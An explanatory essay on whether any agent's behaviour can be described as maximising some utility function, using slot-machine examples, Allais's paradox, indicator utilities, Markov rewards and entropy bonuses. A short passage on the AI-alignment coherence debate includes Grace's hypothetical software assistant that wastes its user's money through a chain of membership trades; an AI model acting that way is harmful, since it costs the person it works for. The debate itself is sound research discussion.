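# Can an agent that sometimes chooses badly be described as a global optimiser with an unusual utility function?

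## What does it mean for an agent to optimise, and when is a choice non-optimal?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that picks among options, usually a person, though the same mathematics applies to an animal, a firm or a computer program. An agent optimises when it prefers the option with the greatest expected value, judged by its own beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the orthodox view that an agent facing uncertainty should choose in this way.

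Agents often seem not to optimise: they guess, toss coins, back long shots, follow habits and try things they believe to be worse. An onlooker can put this down to error, or can suspect that the agent is maximising something, perhaps something odd, over its whole course of action rather than in each single choice. Whether that second reading works depends partly on what "optimal" means, because even in very small examples the same choice can be optimal in one sense and not in another.

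A player can choose between two slot machines, Known and New, and plays New. Known pays 1 with probability 0.6, and the player is sure of that figure. The player does not know the probability that New pays 1, but thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so on average New pays 0.5.

Choosing New looks like a mistake because its average payout is 0.1 lower. But New will pay out half the time, there is a 40% chance that it is really the better machine, and the player may have had some use for finding out whether it is. We can't say in what sense the choice was non-optimal until we know what the player was supposed to be maximising.

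### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for what the agent prefers. For the two machines the simplest choice is 1 for a payout and 0 for nothing. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it may yield, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

where option $L$ gives outcome $O_k$ with probability $p_k$. Known has expected utility 0.6 and New has 0.5.

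When an agent chooses more than once, its history is the sequence of actions and observations up to a given moment, such as "played New, it paid, played New again, it did not pay". A policy is a rule that specifies, for every possible history, which action the agent takes next or the probability of each action. Examples of policies are "always play Known", "play New once, stay with it if it pays, otherwise move to Known", and "toss a coin every time".

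A ranking of outcomes doesn't contain enough information to compare average utilities. Suppose one gamble gives equal chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives equal chances of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. But if only the order of the numbers matters, the 5 could be replaced with 10, and the second gamble would then have the higher average, 5. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem by basing utilities on preferences between lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4.

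Their theorem rests on four assumptions about the agent's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, that order survives when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery C.

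An agent's preferences meet these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. (There is also a technical assumption that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries is worth the same as the single lottery it boils down to.)

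All four conditions have critics. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. They doubt, for example, that a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which an agent with circular preferences pays a little for each trade around the circle and ends up with its original option and less money. Against continuity, people object that no chance of winning \$10 is worth a chance of death, though the same people would cross a road, at some risk of death, to pick up a \$10 bill.

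The best-known problem with the independence axiom comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in the 1950s. The encyclopedia gives a version with a hundred tickets. In one choice, people can have \$2,400 for certain, or a lottery with 33 tickets for \$2,500, 66 for \$2,400 and one for nothing. Many take the certain sum. In another choice, people can have 34 tickets for \$2,400 or 33 tickets for \$2,500, with nothing on the rest. Many now take the 33. If $u(0) = 0$, the first preference requires $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$ and the second requires the reverse, so no assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both. One could call these people irrational, or one could describe the outcomes more finely ("nothing, when I could have had \$2,400 for sure") so that utilities can fit both preferences. Whether a choice is non-optimal can therefore depend on what counts as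 an outcome.

The theorem starts with an agent's preferences and derives a utility function from them. It does not prescribe what the agent should want or require it to calculate anything. If the agent's preferences meet the theorem's conditions, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. This makes it tempting to describe even agents that plainly do no calculations as global optimisers. That description might exclude very little behaviour if the utility function can be chosen freely enough, but that is a separate question.

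The theorem also doesn't directly cover machine New, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities, as Known does, and New has none. Economists since Frank Knight have called choice with known probabilities "choice under risk" and choice without them "choice under uncertainty". Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a richer set of conditions on preferences yields both a utility function and a probability function, which represents the agent's beliefs. So the 0.5 for New is the player's own belief. Another player with exactly the same tastes might put New at 0.7, thinking that casinos set new machines to pay generously, and would be right by the same theory to choose it.

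### Best in fact, best on the evidence, and a good way of choosing

Suppose the player holds the beliefs first given and plays only once, and that the two machines pay out independently. Then there is a 0.2 probability that New pays and Known would not have, a 0.3 probability that Known would have paid and New does not, and a 0.5 probability that the choice makes no difference. So if the player chooses New, there is a 0.7 probability that, in hindsight, no other choice would have done better.

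Philosophers have long distinguished two senses of "optimal". In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart proposed calling an action "right" if it in fact produces the best results and "rational" if it is likely to, on the evidence available to the agent. He added that the rational action is the one that maximises the probable benefit, not the one most likely to produce the greatest benefit. Smart was writing about the general happiness, but the distinction applies equally to an agent choosing between slot machines.

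In an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor must choose between three drugs. One is certain to partly relieve the patient's condition. Of the other two, one will cure the patient completely and one will kill, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe the partial remedy, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better. G. E. Moore had held that one ought to maximise actual value. Persson (2008) reports in *Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do and Ought to Try* that many philosophers have taken Jackson's example to show that Moore was wrong. The example at least shows that an agent can choose well while knowingly giving up any chance of the best outcome.

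Neither sense depends on how the agent reached its choice. Smart noted that someone may reason badly and still hit on the action that the evidence supports. He would call that action irrational because luck, not sound reasoning, led to it. A player who picks Known by tossing a coin has made the choice with the higher expected payoff, but the same method would have picked New just as often.

In 1976 the economist Herbert Simon called behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals within the given constraints, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. A sensible method can also produce a poor result. In Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022), a traveller books the first hotel room that meets a short list of requirements, including being within five miles of a conference. The traveller passes over an excellent cheap room six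 miles away and ends up with a barely adequate one at the top of the price range. Simon's tradition would call the booking rational because the method was. Thorstad prefers to judge the method and the booking separately, and rates the booking lower. Separate judgements are safer here because defences of odd-looking choices often assume that a good method makes the choice good.

A lucky guess, then, is optimal only in the sense that it turned out best. Suppose the player who chose New acted on an unfounded hunch, and New paid out when Known would not have. The evidence still favoured Known, and acting on unfounded hunches is not a good way to find good machines.

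People tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, even when they agree that they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave twenty students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients but would relieve the man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, the gap was 0.70 points. The sample was small, but each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which would if anything have shrunk the effect. Across the whole series of experiments, the subjects Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count.

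Outcomes are still useful as evidence. If an observer does not know what the decider knew, a disaster is some evidence that the decider knew of a danger, or ought to have. An outcome can also inform the next choice. When New pays, the player's reasons for having chosen it are no better than they were, but the player now has reason to raise their estimate of the machine. A column on decision analysis in Amstat News (2026), the American Statistical Association's magazine, argues that good outcomes need auditing as much as bad ones, because people will reuse a shaky process that happened to work.

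### Local and global maximising

So far the unit of assessment has been one choice. The idea of a global optimiser needs a larger unit.

In mathematics, a global maximum is the greatest value a function takes anywhere on its domain, and a local maximum is the greatest value in some neighbourhood. A hill-climber who only steps upwards will reach the top of some hill, but it may not be the highest one. The social theorist Jon Elster applied this distinction to agents in *Ulysses and the Sirens*. An agent maximises locally if it takes the best-looking step at each moment, and globally if it chooses the best whole plan, even where single steps look worse.

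Elster's model of a local maximiser is a simplified version of natural selection. Small random mutations arise in a population, and those that raise an organism's reproductive capacity spread while those that lower it die out. Each mutation that spreads changes which later mutations would be improvements, and the process stops when no available mutation would be an improvement. The local maximum the population reaches depends on the order in which mutations arise.

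Such a process can neither wait nor use indirect strategies, the two abilities that Elster takes to mark a global maximiser. Waiting means turning down an improvement now in order to take a larger one later. Suppose forms A, B and C of a protein have fitness 1, 2 and 3 (illustrative numbers), and a single mutation can turn A into B or C, but none can turn B into C. If B arises first, it spreads, and C is then out of reach. An indirect strategy means accepting a loss now for a larger gain later. Suppose instead that the fitnesses are 2, 1 and 3, and that a single mutation can turn A into B or B into C, but none can turn A into C. C can then be reached only through B, which selection removes because it is less fit than A.

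People can both wait and use indirect strategies. Elster's plainest example of an indirect strategy is investment, in which people consume less this year in order to consume more later. A patent system is an example of waiting, because it slows the spread of today's inventions so that there will be more inventions to spread. Elster describes the general capacity with a phrase from Leibniz, *reculer pour mieux sauter* ("to step back in order to jump better").

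Elster argued that we can presume organisms reach local maxima but must argue that they reach global ones, whereas a person's failure to reach a global maximum needs explaining. This does not rule out selection reaching a global maximum. Both parts of his argument are open to dispute. *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (Paternotte, 2020) shows that biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether selection maximises anything at all. Herrnstein et al. (1993) describe a habit they call melioration, in which people maximise only partially because they ignore or underweight some of the indirect effects of a choice. In their example, a workaholic's long hours make home life worse, which makes work look better by comparison, so the workaholic spends even more time at work. This is hill-climbing, even though the workaholic is able to plan. Waiting and indirect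 strategies are therefore better treated as a test of what global maximising involves than as a description of how people mostly behave.

The test gives a mixed result for the two machines. Playing New gives up 0.1 on average now, which could be the step back in an indirect strategy if the player will return to the machines. But the backward step in Elster's example leads to a position from which C is reachable, whereas playing New mainly provides information, and the player may learn that New is worthless. Whether a choice is a global maximum also depends on the domain. Known is the global maximum over the two options in a single play, but the best policy for a hundred plays may well begin with New.

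An onlooker could therefore watch several players put a coin into New, each giving up the same 0.1 in expected payout, and be looking at quite different things:

- One has a hunch, and New pays: a lucky guess. A close relative is the long shot, where the player knows that the odds are poor but wants something only New might provide. Someone who needs a machine that pays at least nine times in ten has a one-in-ten chance of having found it in New and no chance at all in Known.
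- One has tossed a coin between the machines. This is a random draw, a choice settled by a chance device or by noise, with fixed probabilities.
- One means to come back tomorrow and wants to know what New is like. This is exploration: choosing something other than the option with the highest expected immediate payoff, in a way that can bring information of later use.
- One always takes whichever machine is nearest the door. It is a rule of thumb, and with only 1 at stake the player may reasonably think that working out the averages is more trouble than it is worth.

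## Can every pattern of behaviour be written as maximising some utility function?

Any pattern of behaviour can be written as maximising some utility function if the agent follows a definite rule and the utility function may depend on everything that happens. The proof takes a few lines and applies equally to the player who always takes the machine nearest the door and to one who has worked out the averages. People disagree about whether the result is informative.

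### The indicator utility

Suppose an agent's policy is deterministic, so that it gives a single action after every possible history. (Policies that toss coins need separate treatment.) Call the policy $A$, and write $h_{<k}$ for the history before the agent's $k$-th action, $a_k$. The construction then goes like this:

1. Take any complete history, with all its actions and observations.
2. Check, at each step, whether the agent's action was the one that the policy gives for the history up to that point.
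3. Give the whole history utility 1 if the actions match the policy at every step, and 0 if they fail to match anywhere.

$$U_A(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_k=A(h_{<k}) \text{ for every } k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $A$ ends up with a history of utility 1 under its indicator utility, $U_A$, however the world responds. No history has a higher utility, so no policy has a higher expected utility. Any policy with some chance of departing from $A$ has an expected utility below 1. So $A$ is the only best policy, apart from policies that differ from it only in situations that never arise.

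Suppose a player makes two plays, choosing each time between two machines, Known and New. Each play can go four ways, since the chosen machine either pays or doesn't, so there are 16 possible histories. The player's policy is to play New first, play it again if it pays, and otherwise switch to Known. Four of the 16 histories fit this policy, and the indicator utility assigns 1 to those four and 0 to the other twelve. This utility doesn't measure winnings, so a player who follows the policy and loses twice gets the same utility as one who follows it and wins twice.

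The recipe also works for a player who leaves New when it pays and stays when it doesn't. Over two plays there are eight policies that differ in what the player might do, with two choices for the first machine, two after a payout and two after a loss. Over ten plays there are $2^{1023}$, or about $9 \times 10^{307}$. Each policy maximises its own indicator utility, so knowing only that a player maximises some function of the history doesn't rule out any of them.

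An early draft of Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011), a conference paper on designing artificial agents, contains this construction and introduces it with the word "trivially". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses a similar construction to argue that some reward function would make an artificial agent behave acceptably. The function rewards the agent if and only if its history belongs to the set of acceptable histories. This assumes that the agent can stay within the set whatever the world does. The paper adds that learning such a reward may take too much data in practice.

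It matters that $U_A$ scores the history as a whole. If it gave a point for each action that matched the policy, an agent could sometimes score higher by departing from it. Suppose a player's policy is to play New until it fails to pay, and then go home. Going home after the first loss earns one last point. A player who stays loses that point, but can still earn one by going home after a later loss, and earns more if New pays in the meantime. Scoring the whole history removes the incentive to stay.

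*Zombie Rationality*, a blog post about a quarrel over macroeconomics, gives the economists' version as a proof by contradiction. Suppose there were a set of courses of action that maximised no utility function. Now imagine an agent who wants only to annoy economists, and who gets utility 1 from any course of action in that set and 0 from any other. Every course of action in the set is optimal for that agent, so the set must be empty. The post was supporting a complaint by the economist John Quiggin, who had accused an opponent of using strong textbook assumptions about rationality and then, when the evidence went against them, retreating to a definition under which everybody is rational whatever they do.

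### Does the utility function do any work?

Critics have compared the indicator utility to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the hole. To find out which histories get a 1, one must already know what the agent would do. Suppose an engineer builds a machine to maximise the player's indicator utility. Before each action, the machine has to run a copy of the player's policy, give 1 to the action the copy picks and 0 to the other, and then take the action with the 1. The machine would behave the same way if the engineer removed the scoring and had it take the copy's action directly.

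The reply is that a maximiser is anything that assigns values to its options and picks the one with the highest value, which the machine does. The machine also does what the player would do in every situation, which is all the construction was meant to achieve.

Both sides seem right, because they are defending different claims. A suitable utility function always exists, but an observer can't use it to predict anything. After watching ten plays, an observer can write down two policies that fit all ten, one that chooses New on the eleventh play and one that chooses Known. Each policy has an indicator utility that fits the evidence perfectly. To pick the right utility, the observer needs to know the player's policy, which is enough to predict the next choice without the utility function.

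The indicator utility also doesn't distinguish between departures from the policy. A player who strays from it once in a hundred plays gets 0, and so does a player who ignores it from the start. If New breaks down, we can't infer from the function what the player would like to do instead, but someone who knew that the player wanted money could make a fair guess.

This dispute became prominent through a debate about artificial intelligence. According to coherence arguments, such as money pumps, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will lose out by its own standards. Some people inferred that advanced AI systems would pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that every behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviour that isn't goal-directed, so being a maximiser doesn't imply having goals. One of his examples was a robot that just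 twitches. It isn't trying to twitch as much as possible and takes no precautions against breaking down, but it maximises the utility function that gives 1 to those exact twitches and 0 to everything else.

Ronny Fernandez accepted the logic but thought it missed something. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he proposed that a system is goal-directed when the most efficient way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser. The most efficient way could be the fastest or the one that needs the shortest program. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its moves by working through its code by hand, but it would be faster to ask what move they would make in its position if they wanted to win. A program that predicts the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the world and looks for the actions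 that maximise the robot's indicator utility, and it predicts at least as well.

Shah replied that this wouldn't show that a system is dangerous. Many of his relatives have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. His reply is an objection to judging efficiency from a particular observer's point of view. It is a weaker objection to using program length, which doesn't depend on what the relatives know about computers, though nobody has a general method for finding the shortest program.

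Fernandez's test gives sensible results for the slot machines. If a player always takes the machine nearest the door, the shortest description of their behaviour is that rule, and adding a utility function only makes it longer. If a player chooses different machines in each of a hundred casinos, the description "wants payouts, and believes what the notices say about the odds" might replace a list of thousands of choices.

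In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) made a different objection to Shah. She agreed that coherence rules out no behaviour, but pointed out that it can still make some behaviours more likely than others. Her main reason was that coherence concerns an agent's behaviour together with its actual beliefs and preferences. The agent may not have the preferences that an outsider invents to fit its behaviour.

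In one of her examples, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week. It agrees to pay \$7 for one that adds morning classes, then accepts \$1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays \$6 and can't go to the classes. One can invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence. But suppose the assistant actually prefers better memberships and prefers its user to have more money, and weighs these preferences differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, and it or its makers have a reason to correct this.

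Grace's argument requires preferences that exist separately from behaviour, but some people define preferences by behaviour. She answers them with an example of two parked cars. In the first, a couple are sitting happily together. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but we'd expect the second to drive off eventually. It is harder to say what inside a single agent corresponds to the quarrelling couple, and Grace allows that coherence arguments may not apply to something with nothing like preferences. But if an agent does have preferences, a utility function can fit everything the agent has ever done and still be a false description of it.

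It is unclear how strong the pressure towards coherence might be. Grace herself notes that humans, after hundreds of thousands of years, still make incoherent choices between Allais's lotteries.

### Choosing what counts as an outcome

Those lotteries also show that "maximises expected utility" can rule out behaviour if we fix the list of outcomes first. Let the outcomes be sums of money, with $u(0)=0$ and $u(2500)=1$, and write $x$ for $u(2400)$. Preferring the certain \$2,400 to the gamble (33 tickets for \$2,500, 66 for \$2,400 and one for nothing) requires $x$ to be above $\tfrac{33}{34}$, or about 0.971. Preferring 33 tickets for \$2,500 to 34 for \$2,400 requires $x$ to be below $\tfrac{33}{34}$, so no utility function over sums of money fits both preferences.

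Ignoring ties, a person can make the pair of choices in four ways, two of which are consistent with some value of $x$. If utility is proportional to money, $x$ is 0.96, and the person should take the gamble in the first choice and the 33 tickets in the second. If utility is proportional to the square root of money, $x$ is about 0.980, and the person should take the certain sum and then the 34 tickets. The popular combination is one of the other two, which are not consistent with any value of $x$.

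Now add the finer outcome "nothing, when I could have had \$2,400 for sure", with utility $-d$. Keep $x$ at 0.96. The certain sum now beats the gamble if

$$0.96 > 0.33 + 0.66 \times 0.96 - 0.01d,$$

that is, if $d$ is more than 0.36. The second choice involves no sure thing, so it stays as it was, and the 33 tickets still win. Both popular choices now maximise expected utility. Since utility here is proportional to money, the person must find it as bad to throw away a sure \$2,400 as to lose a further \$900. That is a strong feeling but not an absurd one, and it has consequences elsewhere, because a person who has it should turn down other gambles when the alternative is a sure thing.

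A simpler method is to include the date in each outcome. If the person made the first choice on Monday and the second on Tuesday, we can assign \$2,400 a utility of 0.98 on Monday and 0.96 on Tuesday. As *Zombie Rationality* points out, we can always replace a utility function that seems to change over time with a single function that takes time as an input. This also fits both choices, but it doesn't predict what the person will choose on Wednesday, because \$2,400 could have any utility that day.

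Circular preferences can be written as maximising a utility function just as easily. Suppose an agent takes A when offered A or B, takes B when offered B or C, and takes C when offered C or A. If the outcomes are simply A, B and C, their utilities would have to satisfy $u(A)>u(B)>u(C)>u(A)$, which is impossible. But if "A, when the alternative was B" and "A, when the alternative was C" are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and a single utility function can fit all three choices.

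Sometimes it is plainly right to describe the outcomes in more detail. Grace's example is a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. Someone who looked only at locations would conclude that the airline had run a money pump, but the traveller wanted a few days in Paris. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who will take an apple when there are two in the bowl but won't take the last one, because the guest cares about the difference between taking an apple and taking the last apple.

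So we can't forbid redescribing outcomes, but if we allow every redescription, the axioms rule out no behaviour. The philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Depriving another guest of an apple would count as such a difference, but its being Tuesday normally wouldn't. This seems a good rule, but it requires us to decide first which preferences are rational, and many people had hoped that decision theory could avoid this.

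### Narrower classes of utility function

Another approach is to leave outcomes alone and restrict the functions. The most natural restriction is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at the end and not on how it came about. For the two slot machines, suppose the player cares only about the final number of payouts. With the beliefs that the player started with, the eight policies for two plays give these chances:

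| First play | Second play | Two payouts | One | None | Tastes that make this the only best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | The more payouts the better |
| Known | New after a payout, Known after a loss | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.16 | Wants exactly one |
| Known | Known after a payout, New after a loss | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.20 | Wants two, and failing that would slightly rather have none than one |
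| Known | New | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | — |
| New | Known | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | — |
| New | New after a payout, Known after a loss | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 | — |
| New | Known after a payout, New after a loss | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | The fewer payouts the better |
| New | New | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Wants anything but exactly one |

Five of the eight can still be uniquely best, though some only if the player has peculiar tastes. "Known then New" and "New then Known" can at most tie for best, which happens when the player dislikes winning twice and doesn't care whether they win once or not at all.

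Surprisingly, the sensible-looking policy of trying New, staying if it pays and otherwise moving to Known is not optimal for any utility function over the number of payouts, unless the player is indifferent between all outcomes. It gives the same chance of each number of payouts as following "Known, then New only after a loss" with probability 5/9 and "Known, then New" with probability 4/9. Its expected utility is therefore a weighted average of theirs, so it can be optimal only if those two policies are equally good. They are equally good only when two payouts are worth the same as one. In that case, a player who likes payouts does better with Known both times, and a player who dislikes them does better with New both times.

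If we add that more payouts are always better, only "Known both times" survives. So the same eight policies are all optimal for some function of the history, five are uniquely optimal for some function of the final total, and one is optimal for an increasing function of the total. (With more plays to come, or a higher opinion of New, different policies would win.)

Restricting utility to final states has two weaknesses. It leaves out ordinary preferences about how an outcome was reached, such as wanting to have won honestly. The restriction also has no effect if the final state contains a record of what happened. If the casino logs every play and the log counts as part of the state, a player could have a preference about the log's contents, so the restriction would no longer rule out the indicator utility.

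We could instead require the utility function to be simple. This would exclude most of the $2^{1023}$ functions for ten plays, which would take a long list to write down, but not the indicator utility of a simple policy. "1 if the player always took the machine nearest the door, 0 otherwise" is about as short as the rule it came from. Simplicity is therefore informative only if we compare the utility description with a direct description of the rule, as Fernandez does.

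Economists usually mean a utility function over things that last and keep their value, such as money. In practice they also assume that the function is smooth, so that \$100.01 is worth about as much as \$100. Without smoothness, limiting the function to such resources rules out little behaviour. Allais's choices are hard to fit because the same sums appear in both. If every choice involved new sums, a function that could jump between \$2,400 and \$2,401 would fit almost anything. If the function is smooth and the agent prefers more to less, the function places real limits on what the agent can do, but it no longer covers agents who want something other than these resources, and an agent with an unusual utility function may well be one of them.

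Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error to collect rewards, relies on Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the state that follows. The agent tries to maximise the expected total, usually giving later rewards less weight. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer could convey to an agent in this way. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies that may leave some pairs unranked, and a similar ranking of sequences of states and actions. They included rankings because an instruction such as "reach the goal quickly" doesn't distinguish standing still from walking into a fire.

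"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) considers three kinds of task, defined by a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ordering of behaviours, or a partial ordering of trajectories. It proves that for each kind, there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward captures. It also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or show that none exists.

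*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes two of the counterexamples, each with two states and two actions. In one, the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. In the other, the only acceptable policy takes the second action in the left-hand state and the first in the right-hand state. An agent that takes the second action on the left never reaches the right-hand state, so what it would do there makes no difference under any reward. The same exception for situations that never arise applied to the indicator utility.

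The first counterexample shows a more serious limit, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition behind it. Suppose we want a Markov reward that makes all the policies in some set optimal and no others. This is possible if and only if we can list permitted actions for each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that keep to the lists. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for the rest then works. "Always go in the same direction" fails this condition. Going north everywhere is acceptable, and so is going south everywhere, so every list must include both directions. But the lists then also permit going north in one state and south in another.

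Some sets of acceptable policies can't be captured by a reward only because the policies are all required to be equally good. Abel and colleagues describe a case with two states and two actions, where three of the four policies are acceptable and the fourth, taking the second action in both states, is not. Any reward that makes the first three optimal also makes the fourth optimal. But if the acceptable policies only have to score higher than the bad one, a reward that is lower for the second action than for the first is enough.

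Suppose a player alternates between the two machines, and the state of the casino is the same before every play. A Markov reward can favour New, favour Known or favour neither. Alternating is optimal only if the reward favours neither, in which case everything else the player might do is optimal too. If we include the last machine played in the state, a Markov reward can favour switching. We'd have to make a similar addition to the state for every other way an agent's behaviour might depend on its past.

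None of this contradicts the indicator construction, which lets utility depend on the whole history. Abel and colleagues avoided rewards of that kind partly because it isn't clear that an agent could learn from them, since the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. After ten plays on two slot machines, there are already 1,048,576 possible histories.

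## Can an agent that chooses at random be maximising anything?

The indicator utility works for agents that follow a definite rule. It helps less with a player who tosses a coin between Known and New, or who plays Known about three times in four with no pattern. Under expected utility, a random choice is never better than the best fixed one, so expected utility can't explain why such a player randomises. Other objectives can explain it, but they change what the agent is supposed to care about.

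### Why a mixture can't beat its best ingredient

Suppose the player plays once, choosing Known with probability $q$ and New otherwise. The expected payout is

$$0.6q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 + 0.1q.$$

This rises linearly with $q$, so the best choice is $q=1$. A fair coin gives 0.55, which is better than New and worse than Known. With more options, the expected utility of a random choice is still the average of the options' expected utilities, weighted by the probabilities of choosing them. This average can't be higher than its highest term, and it equals that term only if every option the agent might choose is tied for best.

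An expected-utility maximiser randomises only when it is indifferent between the options, and then any other probabilities would do equally well, including 0 and 1. It therefore has no reason to toss a coin, or to prefer a fair coin to a biased one.

No utility function avoids this, because it follows from the independence axiom. If the third lottery in that axiom is Known itself, mixing Known with it gives Known. So if Known is at least as good as New, it is also at least as good as any mixture of the two.

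Playing many times doesn't change the result. A player who means to toss a coin before each play could do all the tossing in advance and write down what to do in every situation. A random policy is then a lottery over deterministic policies, and it can't beat the best of them. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, cite the corresponding result in reinforcement learning: if an agent can observe the full state of its environment, some deterministic policy always achieves the highest expected total reward. (The argument assumes that the player remembers its past, that no opponent is trying to predict it, and that we are judging one player's average and not the survival of a lineage.)

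People often randomise anyway. In an example from the blog post *Can random actions be optimal?* (2024), a football captain takes penalties against a goalkeeper who dives left 40% of the time and right 60% of the time. If the captain always aims left, he scores 60% of the time. If he aims left 60% of the time and right 40%, he scores only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching. Eysenbach and Levine list reports of it in ants, bees, fish, ducks, pigeons and humans, and mention a comparison in which Yale students nearly always matched while rats almost always chose the better option.

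The indicator construction doesn't help much here. A player who might choose either machine can end up with any of the four one-play histories, so the indicator utility gives 1 to all of them. Every policy is then optimal, including the random one.

One of two ways round this is to include the coin flip in the history. "New after heads, Known after tails" is a deterministic policy for someone who sees the coin land, so it has an indicator utility like any other deterministic policy. This is less natural when the randomness comes from noise in the player's nerves, which the player doesn't observe.

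The other option is to let the objective depend on the probabilities themselves. This makes any random policy trivial to rationalise. If a player chooses Known 73% of the time, we can say they are minimising the distance between $q$ and 0.73. But that is the indicator utility again, and we can't use it to predict what the player would do with a third machine. A useful objective must also determine the probabilities in new situations.

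### A bonus for spreading probability

The best-known objective of this kind adds an entropy bonus to expected utility. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

It is 0 when one option is certain and highest when all the options are equally likely. For two options the highest value is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. The agent now maximises

$$J(p) = \sum_i p_i u_i + \tau H(p),$$

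where $u_i$ is the expected utility of option $i$ and $\tau$ is the weight on the bonus.

To find the best probabilities, consider a small increase in $p_i$. It changes $J$ at the rate $u_i - \tau(\ln p_i + 1)$. If this rate were higher for one option than for another, the agent could gain by moving some probability from the second to the first. So at the optimum $u_i - \tau \ln p_i$ must be the same for every option, which gives

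$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

This is the softmax rule, which economists call the logit rule. With $\tau = 0.1$, Known gets probability $e^6/(e^6+e^5)$, or about 73%.

| Probability of Known | Average payout | Entropy | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 90% | 0.590 | 0.325 | 0.623 |
| 73% | 0.573 | 0.582 | 0.631 |
| 50% | 0.550 | 0.693 | 0.619 |
| 0% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

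The player gives up 0.027 in average payout and gets 0.058 in bonus. If the weight is 0.01, the player chooses New about once in 22,000 plays. If it is 1, the player chooses Known 52% of the time. The size of the weight is meaningful only once we fix the unit of utility, since multiplying all the utilities by ten has the same effect on the player's choices as dividing the weight by ten.

Softmax gives every option some probability, however bad the option is. Moving a tiny probability to an unused option adds a very large amount of entropy relative to the probability moved, so the gain always outweighs the loss in utility. If the casino adds a third machine that never pays, the player will choose it about once in 550 plays.

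The bonus also doesn't depend on what the player might learn. The player chooses New 27% of the time because the player thinks it pays 0.5 on average. That figure would still be 27% if the player knew for certain that New paid exactly half the time and had nothing left to learn about it. Engineers do use entropy bonuses to keep programs trying different actions during training, but the objective rewards variety whether or not it produces information.

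### A floor under every option

An agent that maximises expected utility can also end up with a random policy if its choices are restricted. Suppose the player must give each machine a probability of at least 5%. Expected payout is still linear in the probabilities, so all the remaining probability should go to the best machine. The player chooses Known 95% of the time and New 5% of the time, for an average payout of 0.595.

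The agent in the example follows the epsilon-greedy rule from reinforcement learning, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It takes the greedy choice with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks uniformly from all $n$ options. Each option is therefore chosen with probability at least $\varepsilon/n$, and the greedy one with probability $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/n$. This rule is optimal for an agent that maximises expected payoff subject to those minimum probabilities.

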